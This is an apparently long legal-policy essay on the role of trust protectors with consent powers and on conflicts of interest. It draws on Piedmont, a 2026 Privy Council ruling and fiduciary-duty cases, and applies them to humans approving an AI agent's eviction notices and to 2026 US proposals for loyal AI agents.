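*Piedmont* also involved a divided family. According to the Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *Re Piedmont Trust and Riviera Trust* (2022), a father and daughter had fallen out by 2010 and fought over family companies in the United States and over the trusts in Jersey. The trustees later decided to end both trusts and distribute all their assets, but the beneficiaries disagreed about the proportions. Some argued that the protector had to accept any proposal a reasonable trustee could make.

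Birt, the presiding judge, rejected this. Settlors often appoint an old friend or adviser whose judgement they trust, and he saw no point in doing so if the protector could only test whether decisions were rational, which a lawyer could do better. He gave the example of trustees who decide to pay a large sum to a young grandchild. A court would probably not call this irrational, but many settlors would expect a protector to stop it. In the Narrow Role, he wrote, a protector would be "helpless" against such a decision, however bad it seemed for the beneficiaries.

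Birt did not equate protectors with trustees, however. Protectors may not make the decision themselves or withhold consent to get the one they prefer, and they will often have to consent to a proposal that benefits someone even though they can think of a better one. In an email of September 2020, the protector had suggested a specific distribution, and the beneficiaries who favoured the Narrow Role complained that it was dictating terms. Birt agreed that an ultimatum would have exceeded the protector's powers, but he read the email as a suggestion. His best evidence was that the protector later consented to something very different.

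Gloster found this position unstable. If a protector's view of the merits counts, she argued, a protector who knows of a better option should refuse. But a protector can prefer one option without thinking the other wrong. A head teacher who would have chosen the zoo can still approve a class trip to the museum, and refuse a trip to a casino. Her better point, taken from the A branch's counsel, was that Birt never explained when a protector must give way. In cases less clear than the museum or the casino, a protector therefore has only their own judgement to go on.

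Bedell Cristin's *Jersey Court declines to follow Bermuda Court on the role of protectors* (2021) notes that the ruling also entitles protectors to understand the trustee's reasons before they decide. Protectors need those reasons in either role, because nobody can tell from the proposal alone whether the trustee overlooked something relevant. The same is true of a draft eviction notice.

### How the Privy Council reasoned

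The Privy Council's five judges unanimously reversed the Bermudian courts on 19 March 2026. Briggs and Richards, who wrote for all of them, began by asking what constraints the deeds placed on the protectors, given the context and the general law, rather than choosing between the two roles. They held that a consent requirement on its own leaves its holder almost entirely free. To win, the A branch therefore had to identify a restriction, not just show that the Narrow Role would work more smoothly.

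The deeds did not expressly restrict the veto. Clarke had relied on the ordinary meaning of "protector", someone who keeps others safe from a breach of trust. But a protector who judges the merits also protects people, by blocking lawful decisions that stray too far from what the family expects.

The general law still imposed the usual fiduciary duties on these protectors, and probably a professional's duty of care. Those duties determine whose interests a protector serves and how carefully, but they don't stop the protector from considering whether a proposal is a good one.

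The A branch replied that a protector who guards the beneficiaries' rights can check only whether trustees act lawfully, because beneficiaries can require nothing more of trustees. Briggs and Richards called this view "blinkered", because a settlor who appoints both trustees and protectors gives the beneficiaries the benefit of both. The argument also conflicted with the A branch's acceptance that a settlor could create the Wider Role in express words. That would be impossible if beneficiaries had no interest in anything beyond lawfulness.

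The judges then checked their reading against the rest of the deed and found three provisions that supported it. One let the protectors waive the need for their consent, either for a single matter or permanently. Kawaley and Gloster had taken this as a sign that the protectors' role was minor. Briggs and Richards thought it would be strange to appoint someone to catch unlawful decisions and then let them stop checking whenever they chose. Letting someone with a discretion decide that they no longer need it is less strange.

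Under another provision, if the protectors could not agree, the trustees had to consult each of them and consider their views, but could then proceed. The Bermudian judges had again taken this as a sign of the protectors' low status. But if the protectors' task was to check lawfulness, the trustees could go ahead even when one protector believed they were about to break the law. One would at least expect the deed to make the trustees take legal advice first. The clause makes more sense if the protectors are disagreeing about whether a lawful plan is wise.

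The third provision was the list of decisions that needed consent, which covered only payments of capital and dealings with important shareholdings. Such a limited list makes more sense if the settlor wanted a second opinion on the merits of the few largest decisions. A settlor who wanted a check on lawfulness would probably want it for every decision, since any breach of trust matters.

This last inference is weaker than the other two. Checking costs money, so a settlor might sensibly limit even a legal check to the decisions where a mistake would be most expensive. But the judges also reasoned that the deeds did not require protectors to be lawyers, and that a settlor who appoints a reputable trust company can usually rely on it to take its own legal advice.

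On cost and duplication, Briggs and Richards noted that nobody had produced evidence of how the Wider Role works in practice. Trustees who keep protectors informed while a plan develops should not face much delay, and any extra expense would be small compared with trusts worth billions. Deadlock was a more serious objection, because the case was an example of it. But they held that a settlor who requires consent deliberately builds in the possibility of deadlock, and that both sides have a duty to look for common ground.

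Such deadlocks do happen. Mondaq's *In the representation of summit services* describes a Jersey case in which the court blessed a trustee's decision although the protector had refused consent. In a dispute described by the law firm Stewarts, the court declined to order the protector to consent, which shows that a court's blessing does not necessarily allow a plan to proceed.

Finally, the judges refused to imply a term that would limit the protectors to the Narrow Role. The trusts worked without one, and the term could hardly be so obvious that it didn't need to be written down, since experienced judges had disagreed about it.

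The decision concerns particular deeds, and a settlor can still choose the Narrow Role by saying so. But the parties agreed that the consent clauses were standard and widely used, so the reasoning will apply to many other trusts with fiduciary protectors.

### Bargaining with a veto

An approver who can refuse a good proposal can also demand something in return for accepting it. The main legal limit on this is the proper purpose rule.

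The leading English case involved JKX Oil & Gas, whose board feared a corporate raid, an attempt to gain control through a minority shareholding without paying the other shareholders a proper price. The company's constitution allowed the board to restrict the rights attached to shares whose holders failed to comply with a statutory request for information. The UKSC Blog's *Eclairs Group Ltd & Anor v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015) explains that the board could use this power only to encourage the holders to comply or to penalise them for not doing so. The board had grounds to act, because it had reason to suspect a hidden agreement between the shareholders. But the Supreme Court ruled against the board because it had acted to influence a shareholders' vote, which SCC Online reports was not part of the power's purpose.

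The board had done something its powers allowed, but for the wrong reason. Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court rules on the duty of directors to exercise powers* (2015) quotes the court's description of the test as "necessarily subjective", since the test depends on what the decision-makers had in mind. The Privy Council applied the same rule to a trust in *Grand View v Wong* (2022), where a trustee with a power to add and exclude beneficiaries had used it to shut out the family the trust existed to benefit.

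Briggs and Richards cite both cases and apply the rule to vetoes. Protectors may not use a veto over one matter to push trustees into accepting their views on another that does not require the protectors' consent. For example, a protector may veto a share sale because the price is too low, but not because the protector dislikes the trustees' choice of accountant. Under *Piedmont*, a protector also may not hold out for one particular outcome, even on the matter that does require consent.

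This second limit is hard to enforce. A protector who intends to refuse everything except a favourite plan can hide that intention and find a plausible fault in each alternative. A court can look for a pattern over several proposals, as Birt did when he noted that the protector had eventually accepted a plan quite unlike its own suggestion, but a single refusal provides little evidence of intent.

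The rule against trading one matter for another carries over easily to AI approvers. An employee who refuses sound notices until the association hires another caseworker may be right about the staffing, but the association did not give them the veto to bargain over it. The rule against holding out for a preferred outcome carries over less well. A protector who dictates the decision takes a power that the settlor gave to the trustee, but many approval systems let the reviewer edit the agent's proposal, so an employee who replaces a notice with a repayment plan may be doing what the deployer intended. The *Piedmont* limit therefore applies fully only where the approver can do no more than approve or refuse.

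### The case for keeping AI approvers to a narrow check

The Privy Council could dismiss cost in a few sentences because it was dealing with a handful of decisions and large sums of money. With about 200 notices a day, cost is a serious argument. An employee with two and a quarter minutes per notice might be able to confirm that the arrears are large enough, the warning letters went out and nothing obvious is missing from the file. Deciding whether eviction is the best course could require telephoning the tenant, which would delay the other cases.

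According to Gloster, the protectors' counsel in Bermuda proposed getting around this by letting protectors in the Wider Role look closely at important proposals and check smaller ones only for reasonableness. The A branch's counsel replied that this flexibility had no principle behind it and just let protectors adopt the Narrow Role whenever the Wider one was inconvenient. This objection is stronger against an individual reviewer, who may choose the quick check for convenience, than against a deployer that decides beforehand which cases deserve more time.

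Consistency matters more for approvers than it did for protectors. The Bermudian protectors were dealing with one extended family, and nobody could complain that a different family's protectors had been more generous. A housing association has hundreds of tenants in similar positions. If one employee refuses notices to parents of young children and a colleague approves them, two households with the same debts and number of children receive different treatment because of who was on shift.

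A duty to name a defect would also make it harder for prejudice to influence refusals. An employee who could refuse for any reason could spare the tenants they like and let the agent proceed against the rest. Each refusal might look kind on its own, but the tenants whose notices went through would have good reason to object. Under the Narrow Role, the employee would have to identify a defect in the notice, and a manager could check whether it existed.

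A reviewer may also lack the competence to judge the merits. Someone who has never met the tenants, knows little about benefits and sees only a summary may have no better idea than the agent of what should happen to a household, and their independent view could be worse than none. But the same objection applies to judging lawfulness, because such a reviewer may not know much about housing law either.

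Gloster's central argument, that the real decision belongs to the trustee, is weaker when applied to an AI agent. A settlor chooses trustees for their judgement and gives them duties to go with it. The association may use an agent for its speed in reading files, and may have kept a person in the process because it does not want to leave the judgement to the agent.

### The case for letting them judge the merits

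If the approver only has to check lawfulness, the association could probably give most of the work to software. A program can compare the arrears with a threshold, look for two warning letters and calculate a notice period, and it can apply the same tests to the last case of the day as to the first. In the programmer example, an automated check is already the default on many plans. Deciding whether a reasonable landlord could have reached this decision is less mechanical, but an association that wanted only this check could send the doubtful cases to a lawyer. Briggs and Richards made the same observation about trusts whose deeds let anyone, lawyer or not, be a protector.

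On this view, a human approver is worth having because of what they know about the people affected. The protectors in the Bermudian case were companies, but according to the B branch's account, which Gloster appends to her judgment, their first directors included the family's own advisers. A note from 1994 records that the family wanted "only persons whom they know well and in whom they have complete trust". Professional protectors can therefore have the personal knowledge one would expect of a family friend.

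A housing officer who has visited the estate for ten years may know that a tenant always pays after the harvest season, or missed appointments because of a new baby. The agent can use such facts only if somebody has recorded them. A contractor in another city who sees only the agent's summary has no such knowledge, so giving them the Wider Role would add discretion but no information. The case for the Wider Role therefore depends heavily on whom the deployer appoints and what it lets them see.

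The consistency objection is also weaker than it seems. An approver confined to lawfulness would have to approve two lawful proposals even if they treated similar tenants very differently. An approver who may judge the merits can at least notice the difference, and the association can reduce arbitrary refusals by asking for written reasons and comparing them.

### A lawful notice and a benefits error

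The two roles can lead to different decisions in cases like this one. A tenant owes ten weeks' rent because the benefits office stopped her housing payments by mistake. She expects the office to correct the error and pay the missing money within a month. Assume that the law allows the association to give notice for arrears of this size whatever their cause. The agent drafts a notice that is correct in every detail.

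Although the notice is lawful, whether the Narrow Role requires consent depends on what the agent considered. If the file contains a letter from the benefits office and the agent took no account of it, the agent ignored something plainly relevant. By the standard Gloster set out, this is a good reason to refuse even under the Narrow Role.

The letter may not be in the file, perhaps because the tenant explained the mistake to the employee by telephone. Gloster thought that a protector in the Narrow Role should pass on what they know about the family so that the trustees can take it into account. By analogy, the employee should withhold consent for now and give the agent the information, because a properly informed landlord would have it. If nobody has told the employee or the agent about the mistake, neither role will help the tenant.

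The roles give different answers only if the agent knew about the error and proposed the notice anyway. Suppose the agent pointed out that the benefits office had twice promised to pay and had not, and that the notice would not take effect for two months, by which time the money might have arrived. Another landlord would wait, but the decision is not unreasonable. In the Narrow Role, the employee may tell the association that they think the notice is a mistake, but must then approve it.

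In the Wider Role, the employee may refuse but is not obliged to. They might reasonably think that a threat of eviction will frighten someone who has done nothing wrong, and that a month's delay will do the association very little harm. An employee who would slightly have preferred to wait can still approve the notice, just as Birt expected protectors to consent to many decisions they would not have made themselves. They should not refuse merely because they like this tenant, or delay the case to embarrass the manager who introduced the agent.

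The Wider Role gives the better result here, because the error is not the tenant's fault and a short delay does little harm. But the example favours it, since the employee knows the important fact and has time to think about it. If the employee knew only that the tenant was ten weeks behind, the Wider Role would let them act on a hunch. And in the first two versions of the case, where somebody has overlooked or never received the crucial information, a conscientious narrow check protects the tenant just as well.

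Refusal does not resolve the case either. The trustees and protectors in the Bermudian litigation had a duty to look for common ground, but an AI agent has none and may submit the same notice again the next day, when a different employee is at the desk. To prevent this, the association has to attach the refusal and its reasons to the case, and name someone to decide the case if the agent and the approver keep disagreeing.

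### Standing approvals, split panels and the choice of actions

A deployer can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down which role it wants. Mondaq's *Trust protectors watchdogs or independent decision makers*, written before the Privy Council's ruling, warned that settlors who did not consider the scope of a consent clause might get a protector with a different role from the one they had in mind. An association could tell its staff to approve any lawful reminder letter but to judge every eviction notice on its merits. If the manual does not specify a role, the Privy Council's reasoning suggests that an approver should not assume a duty to approve whatever is lawful. The system's setup can then give some idea of what the deployer wanted, much as the three provisions did in the Bermudian deeds.

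The choice of which actions need consent is one clue to whether an approver may consider their merits. If an association lets the agent send reminders freely but requires consent for every eviction notice, it has singled out its gravest decisions, which suggests that it wants a person to consider whether each is right. Requiring consent before a coding tool runs any command that could alter the system looks more like a general safety check. The inference is weaker than it was for the trusts, because human attention is scarce and a deployer may limit even a legal check to a few types of action.

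The freedom to grant standing approval is another. The Bermudian deeds allowed protectors to waive consent, or to give it in advance through "a general written consent referring to one or more matters", in the words quoted by the Supreme Court of Bermuda. This is much like a "don't ask again" button. A programmer who presses that button for a harmless command is deciding how much supervision they want on their own computer. It would be odd for the association to let an employee whose task was to catch unlawful eviction notices press it for every notice in a tower block. It would be just as troubling if the task was to judge the merits, because the employee would be deciding about households whose cases had not yet arisen. A waiver clause in a professionally drafted deed is also better evidence of intention than a button that a software company added for convenience and the association never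 thought to remove.

Some deployers may ask two people to approve the same action. Under the Bermudian deeds, if the protectors disagreed, the trustees could proceed once they had considered both views. That rule is tolerable when approvers disagree about the merits of a lawful plan. If one of two housing employees believes that a notice is unlawful, the association should get legal advice before it does anything else.

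Even for disagreements about the merits, copying the clause would be risky. The trustees who heard both protectors had a legal duty to take their views seriously before going ahead. An agent that receives two conflicting comments might ignore them, and it has no duty to the tenant. A safer rule for evictions would be to hold back the notice when the panel splits and send the case to a named manager, who would have to read both opinions and decide.

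## Whose interests an approver serves, and conflicts of interest

An approver who may judge the merits of a notice needs to know whose interests the decision should serve. The association gets back a flat and the tenant loses a home, and reading the file carefully will not settle which should weigh more. A protector can look at the trust deed, which identifies the beneficiaries, but the housing employee has a job description that may not mention tenants' interests.

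### The deployer, the user, the affected party and the public

The deployer has the most obvious claim to an approver's loyalty. It pays the approver, and English law implies a duty of faithful service into every employment contract. That duty is usually narrower than a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. Employees may not sell their employer's secrets, but they may put their own families' interests first when negotiating a pay rise.

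The user is whoever gave the agent its task. A programmer is usually both the user and the approver. At the association, the user might be an arrears manager who told the agent to go through the accounts. The manager may want a lower arrears figure by the end of the quarter, but the association exists to house people and may lose money on a badly chosen eviction. An employee who takes "serving the association" to mean pleasing this manager may serve neither the association nor the tenant.

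The notice most directly affects the tenant's household, though the family at the top of the waiting list has a stake too.

Finally, an approver might serve the wider public, such as the taxpayers who fund emergency housing. Some professionals owe duties to the public even when they conflict with a client's interests. For example, a lawyer may not mislead a court to help a client. But these duties are mostly prohibitions. Members of the public want incompatible things, so nobody could be single-mindedly loyal to them all, and an approver's duty to the public can hardly go beyond refusing actions that are unlawful or would seriously harm outsiders.

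An approver could owe the deployer faithful service, the tenant careful consideration and everyone else restraint. These duties can mostly coexist, but they become hard to reconcile when one party is entitled to exclusive loyalty. The law on conflicts of interest developed around that case.

### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

The no-conflict rule forbids fiduciaries to put themselves in a position where their own interest, or a duty to someone else, could conflict with their duty to the person they serve (the principal). A protector who decides on a sale of the trust's shares while secretly hoping to buy them breaches this rule even if the sale falls through. The no-profit rule forbids fiduciaries to keep any gain from their position without permission. A protector who accepts a present from a grateful buyer breaches it even if the price was excellent for the family.

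The leading recent case on profits is the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Three men in senior positions diverted a business opportunity away from the companies they worked for. They had broken away by May 2011, and in October 2012 their new company won a contract with the family whose business they and their former companies had been pursuing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the trial judge put their profits at US$179 million. The judge let them keep a quarter for the work they had done, so they had to hand over US$134 million plus interest.

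The men argued that they should not have to pay if they could have made the same profit without breaching any duty. All seven judges dismissed the appeal. Briggs, writing for a majority of four, held that such a profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it. The fiduciary must reveal it and pay it over, whether or not there was a separate breach of duty. The rule is meant to deter, because people who know they will lose any gain have less reason to give in to temptation. A defence of "I would have made it anyway" would give them some hope of keeping it. A court can still let the fiduciary keep an allowance for work and skill, as the trial judge did.

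The other three judges reached the same result for different reasons. Leggatt thought the name "profit rule" misleading. In his view, the rule is that fiduciaries must not use the principal's property, information or opportunities for their own benefit, and the principal must show that the breach caused the profit. This difference could matter for approvers. If an association pays its employee a bonus for fast work, the employee has arguably made a profit out of the position, which Briggs's version of the rule covers. Under Leggatt's version, a tenant would have a much harder claim, because the bonus did not come from anything that belonged to the tenant.

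It would be strange for an employee to hand over a bonus to the tenants whose notices they approved, which suggests that the full set of fiduciary rules does not fit someone paid by the other side.

### Curing a conflict

The founding document can authorise a conflict in advance. A settlor who makes a beneficiary the protector knowingly accepts that person's stake in the trust. But allowing someone to hold the office does not necessarily allow them to use it in every self-interested way. In the Bermudian dispute over trust accounts, the protector was also the principal beneficiary, and the court still required his reasons to be ones that a protector without a stake could have given.

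The principal can also consent, but the consent must be fully informed. A vague warning that the fiduciary "may have other interests" is not enough. Children and unborn descendants cannot consent for themselves.

A fiduciary with a conflict of interest can stand aside if someone else is available to make the decision. Under the deed that Briggs and Richards analysed, the consent requirement lapses while the trust has no protector. A sole protector who resigned over a conflict would therefore leave the trustees with no check until a successor took over.

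Court approval is slower, but it can help where the conflict is hard to avoid. Mourant, a law firm, describes a Guernsey case about a protector's decision to bring trusts onshore, although they would pay more tax there. Adult beneficiaries took part in the decision alongside independent directors. They recorded their interests when they made the decision in principle, and leading counsel and the lawyers for the children and unborn beneficiaries gave their views on the possible conflict in advance. The court approved the decision knowing all this. Bedell Cristin's conditions for such approval include good faith, a proper purpose, a result that a reasonable fiduciary could have reached, and no conflict that undermines the decision.

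Most of these cures work badly for a person who approves an AI agent's actions. A settlor can appoint a conflicted protector because the property was the settlor's to give, but an association that authorises its own employee's conflict is waiving a safeguard that partly protects other people. The tenant could in theory consent, but somebody would have to explain the conflict before the notice went out, and few tenants would agree to let a conflicted employee decide whether to evict them. Asking a court to approve the arrangement for one notice in 200 would be impractical.

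The approver's remaining option is to stand aside, which is much easier in an office than in a trust because a colleague can take over the case in two minutes. For a conflict that affects the whole team, such as a shared bonus, the association would need a reviewer from outside the team.

### The protector who enforced the settlors' wishes

Fiduciaries can also serve the wrong person without gaining anything themselves. *In the Matter of the A and B Trusts*, a 2012 decision of Jersey's Royal Court, concerned the protector of two discretionary trusts. Most of the adult beneficiaries no longer wanted him as protector. According to Mondaq, their main complaint was that he saw himself as the guardian of the dead settlors' wishes and was either uninterested in or hostile to the beneficiaries. They also alleged that he had failed several times to supervise the trustees properly.

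The protector told the court that he understood his duty to act in the beneficiaries' best interests, but that he also thought it his duty to ensure that the trustees kept broadly to the settlors' wishes, with some allowance for changing circumstances. The judge, Howard Page, thought this view of the job was the root of the problem, though many people would find it reasonable. Briggs and Richards quote him as saying that the protector had a "misconceived view of himself as the living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes".

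Page argues that settlors, having given the property away, cannot insist that trustees do what they want. Settlors often leave a letter of wishes, an informal note about how they would like the trustees to use their discretion, which the trustees must consider but need not follow. A protector with limited powers of this kind can't make those wishes binding either. He can do his best to see that the trustees consider them, but from the moment he accepts the office, his "paramount duty is to the beneficiaries".

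According to Mondaq, the mistake led the protector to interfere too much in some parts of the trusts' management and to neglect his duties in others. Law Journals' *Re the A Trust [2012] JRC169A* adds that he attacked the beneficiaries vigorously during the litigation while maintaining that he felt no hostility towards them. The court found that the breakdown in relations was harming the trusts. WealthBriefing reports that the court suspended his powers and ordered his removal.

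The decision seems to conflict with *Piedmont*, where Birt would have let a protector block a large payment to a young grandchild because of the settlor's wishes. The two are consistent if a settlor's wishes are evidence about what is good for the beneficiaries. A grandmother's belief that sudden wealth ruins nineteen-year-olds is a good reason to hesitate over a large payment, but a much weaker one if the grandchild is sensible and needs the money for an operation. A protector who still refuses because the grandmother would have refused is enforcing her wishes at the expense of the person she wanted to help.

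### An approver who carries out the employer's wishes

An employee might see the job in much the same way, reasoning that the association wants its rent and so the notices should go out. The comparison with the Jersey protector is only partly fair, because the settlors were dead and had no further rights over the property, whereas the association still owns the flats and can give its staff lawful instructions. An employee who applies a written policy on arrears is doing what they agreed to do.

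The comparison is closer when the employee acts on wishes that nobody has expressed. Perhaps no one has asked the employee to clear the list by Friday, but the manager looked annoyed the last time they refused a notice. The protector also acted on the settlors' wishes as he understood them, and they could not correct him. The association can correct its employee, but it may never learn what the employee thinks it wants.

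Staff guidance would do less harm if approvers treated it as trustees treat a letter of wishes, which they consider but need not follow. If the guidance is that tenants with three months' arrears should normally receive a notice, an approver would allow the notice unless there was a good reason to refuse it. This works only where the guidance leaves room for judgement. A firm rule is an instruction, so if it is unfair to tenants, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote it.

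### Loyalty to two sides at once

Even an employee with a sensible view of the guidance works for an organisation that gains from the notices they approve. If the employee also owed loyalty to the tenant, they would have two principals with opposing interests. The no-conflict rule covers this situation as well as self-interest. A fiduciary may normally act for two such principals only if both give informed consent.

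Privacy lawyers have argued about a similar problem for a decade. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed that companies that hold large amounts of personal data, such as Facebook, should become "information fiduciaries" and owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Like doctors and lawyers, these companies know a great deal about people who have to trust them and cannot easily check what they do.

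Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A company that earns its money from targeted advertising does better when users spend more time on its site and reveal more about themselves, even if this is bad for them. Doctors also face conflicts, for example when they are paid for each procedure, but their business is not supposed to depend on making patients ill. So a duty of loyalty would either require these companies to abandon their business model, which Balkin did not propose, or be too weak to protect anyone. Khan and Pozen also feared that a weak duty would look like reform and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

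Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so if the law requires a company to be loyal to its users, obeying it wrongs no shareholder. Andrew Tuch pointed out in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that many corporations, including those that manage other people's investments, already owe fiduciary duties to clients while their directors owe duties to the company. In *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King apply the same answer to AI agents, noting that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

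The replies are convincing about the legal conflict but much less so about the incentives. An employer cannot lawfully order its staff to break the law, so if a statute gave tenants a right to the housing employee's loyalty, the employment contract would have to give way. But the employee would still depend on the association for a salary, a reference and a promotion. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* by the law firm ZwillGen (2026) points out that checklists and monitoring can support careful work, but that loyalty is hard to audit from outcomes. A manager can see whether the employee missed a warning letter, but nobody can see whether the employee read the file with a slight preference for saying yes.

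Professionals who serve a client while someone else pays them have some help in resisting pressure from the payer. ZwillGen describes a system in which the licensed professional owes the client loyalty and a regulator can revoke the licence. A pharmacist employed by a chain can refuse to dispense a dangerous prescription and truthfully tell the manager that dispensing it would put their own registration at risk. The housing employee has no licence, so they cannot give a manager that reason for refusing.

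Khan and Pozen's objection is also especially strong for evictions, because the landlord's gain is always the tenant's loss. A duty to consider each tenant's case honestly and carefully avoids the objection, because it does not require the employee to prefer the tenant. The employee must only keep the association's gain from affecting whether they read the file, believe what is in it or report what is wrong with it.

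### The 2026 proposals for loyal agents

Two American proposals from 2026 would create duties of loyalty for AI agents. Both were written with consumers in mind, such as someone who asks an agent to book a hotel and does not want it to choose a more expensive one that pays the agent's maker a commission.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want to make developers and deployers fiduciaries for the users of their agents. They reject putting the duty on the software, partly because it has no assets to pay a judgment. They ask Congress to legislate because they doubt that courts would impose the duty under existing agency law, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent. Their model is the 1974 federal pensions statute, under which a company is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The duty would apply only when an agent acts on a user's behalf with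 delegated authority, and would begin in sectors such as healthcare and finance.

They list four obligations. Developers and deployers would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and keep it from steering users towards the company's own products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also have to get the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. This last obligation makes the user an approver but places no duty on the user, whom it exists to protect.

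The other proposal is a discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal on their behalf with a large online platform, defined as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. According to the office's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), agents will act with "a duty of loyalty to their user". The draft's section on duties uses neither "loyalty" nor "fiduciary", but the duties it lists are close to both. An agent may not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user foreseeable harm or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can inspect. Users cannot waive these duties,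 even by agreeing to terms of service.

The draft's wording places the duties on the software, which the Stanford brief warns against. The draft addresses this by requiring the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and by holding the provider responsible for a pattern of violations. Warner introduced the bill in July 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the duties in the introduced version as "fiduciary-style" and says they in effect bind providers. It also says the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

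Neither proposal puts a duty on human approvers as such. Warner's draft comes close in two places. A user who runs an agent purely for themselves counts as a provider, so the person who presses "approve" could be legally responsible for the agent's good behaviour, though only towards themselves. The draft also forbids an agent to transfer the user's authority to another entity unless the user expressly agrees and the new holder takes on the same duties. An outside firm hired by a provider might well be such a holder if its staff could rewrite the agent's purchases, but probably not if they could only approve or reject them, because a veto doesn't let its holder act for the user.

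For the housing association, the bigger gap is that both proposals protect the user, which is the association itself, because it gave the agent the task. If a rule of this kind applied to its agent at all, the agent would have to be loyal to the association as landlord. This would protect the association against a software company that wanted to sell it something, but it would do nothing for the tenant. An approver who took the rule as a guide would favour the association, their employer, even more.

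### Affected parties who want opposite things

The people an approver might protect also have conflicting interests. The tenant wants to stay in the flat, and the family on the waiting list wants to move in. If the employee had to serve all of them, any decision might seem to betray someone.

In the Bermudian case, Brian Green, counsel for the A branch, argued this way against the Wider Role. Trustees of a discretionary trust may give money to one beneficiary and nothing to another, because the deed gives them what he called authority to discriminate. They must duly consider everyone's claims but need not show that each payment serves the beneficiaries as a group. He argued that protectors had no such authority. They owed their duty to the whole class, so they could not weigh one member's claim against another's and could only check that the trustees had considered everybody properly.

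Briggs and Richards replied that the argument either was circular or proved too much. Green accepted that a settlor could expressly give protectors the Wider Role in a discretionary trust, which would be impossible if a duty to the class always prevented protectors from judging a payment to one member. The law must therefore recognise that protectors have whatever discretion their job requires. In the judges' words, a fiduciary duty is "moulded by, and to, the function" that the fiduciary has taken on.

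Loyalty to a class allows different outcomes for different members, and does not require a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied. A trust protector may approve a large payment to a grandchild who is ill and nothing for one who is rich, but may not favor a grandchild for reasons unconnected with the trust, such as a friendship with the child's father.

This partly answers the worry about the waiting list. If the association's approvers are there to help it house people fairly, an employee can approve the eviction of someone who could pay and won't, partly for the sake of a family in a hostel. But the comparison with the grandchildren is weaker than it looks, because they had no right to any particular payment, while the tenant has a legal right to stay in the flat until the association ends the tenancy lawfully. Taking away someone's home to benefit a stranger therefore needs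 a better reason than withholding a gift.

A trust deed also defines who belongs to the class of beneficiaries. Without a similar definition, an employee can reach almost any result by choosing whose interests to count. Many evictions seem to benefit somebody if the employee counts people on the waiting list, but hardly any do otherwise. Counting neighbours who complain about noise could change the result again. The deployer should decide in advance whose interests count and write it down, since an employee with two minutes per case will otherwise count whoever comes to mind.

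Deployers might use the Privy Council's reasoning to avoid the duty by redefining the approver's function. If an approver's duties depend on their function, an association could say that this function is to protect its rental income. It may be entitled to do so, but then the employee is not a fiduciary for tenants in any useful sense, and the association should not tell tenants that a member of staff looks after their interests.

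### Three approvers with something to gain

The first example is an employee whose pay depends on throughput. Suppose the association pays £1 for every case the employee closes, whichever way they decide. Approving an eviction takes two minutes, while refusing one takes eight because the employee has to write down a reason and return the case to the agent. The employee therefore earns £30 an hour by approving evictions and £7.50 an hour by refusing them, even though no one has offered a reward for evictions.

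The problem is that the employee earns more for one answer than for the other. Payment alone is acceptable, since a fiduciary may take pay that the founding document allows, as the Bermudian protectors did. Disclosure would not help much, because tenants can do nothing with the information and the association already knows. Standing aside would not help either if every colleague works on the same terms. The practical remedy is to pay by the hour, or at least to credit refusals with the time they take. An hourly wage doesn't remove the pressure of a 200-case queue, but it stops the employee from losing money by being careful.

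The second approver works for the company that sells the agent, as can happen when the company includes human review in its service. Every refusal suggests that the company's product made a mistake, and the contract comes up for renewal each year.

Walkers' *Removal of a protector* (2025) describes a close parallel from Guernsey. After a trust's original beneficiary died, the trustee wanted to change how it invested the fund because the new beneficiary's tax position was very different. Some of the protectors had personal interests in the companies that managed the investments, and they resisted. Collas Crill reports that they refused to attend a meeting of the protectors unless the trustee first guaranteed that the existing managers would keep some of the assets. The court found what Mondaq calls an "un-managed conflict of interest" and removed them. They may sincerely have thought the managers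 were good, but demanding a guarantee before the discussion started made it very hard to believe that they were thinking about the beneficiary.

Some conflicts can be managed, as the word "un-managed" implies. The vendor's reviewer has a reason to approve notices, so the approvals deserve suspicion, whereas in the Guernsey case the refusals were suspect because the protectors had a reason to resist change. A reviewer who knows the agent's usual errors may also be the best person to catch them. The association could therefore let the vendor's staff block a notice on their own but require an association employee to approve one. The association should also own the record of refusals, so that the vendor's staff don't have to report the agent's failures to their own employer.

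The association may consent to the vendor's conflict on its own behalf to save money, but it can't consent for the tenant. If the approver owes the tenant even a duty of care, a contract between the association and the vendor does not reduce that duty.

The third approver would gain from the action itself. The employee opens a file and finds that the flat would go to their sister's family, who are next on the list. A 2009 Jersey case, *Representation of Centre Trustees*, shows the harm that can result when someone with such a conflict keeps their veto. According to Mondaq, two trusts each owned half of a company, and the protector of one had set up the other. At the protector's request, the company divided the proceeds of a sale very unevenly, in favour of the trust the protector had set up. The protector then offered to buy the other trust's assets for one dollar.

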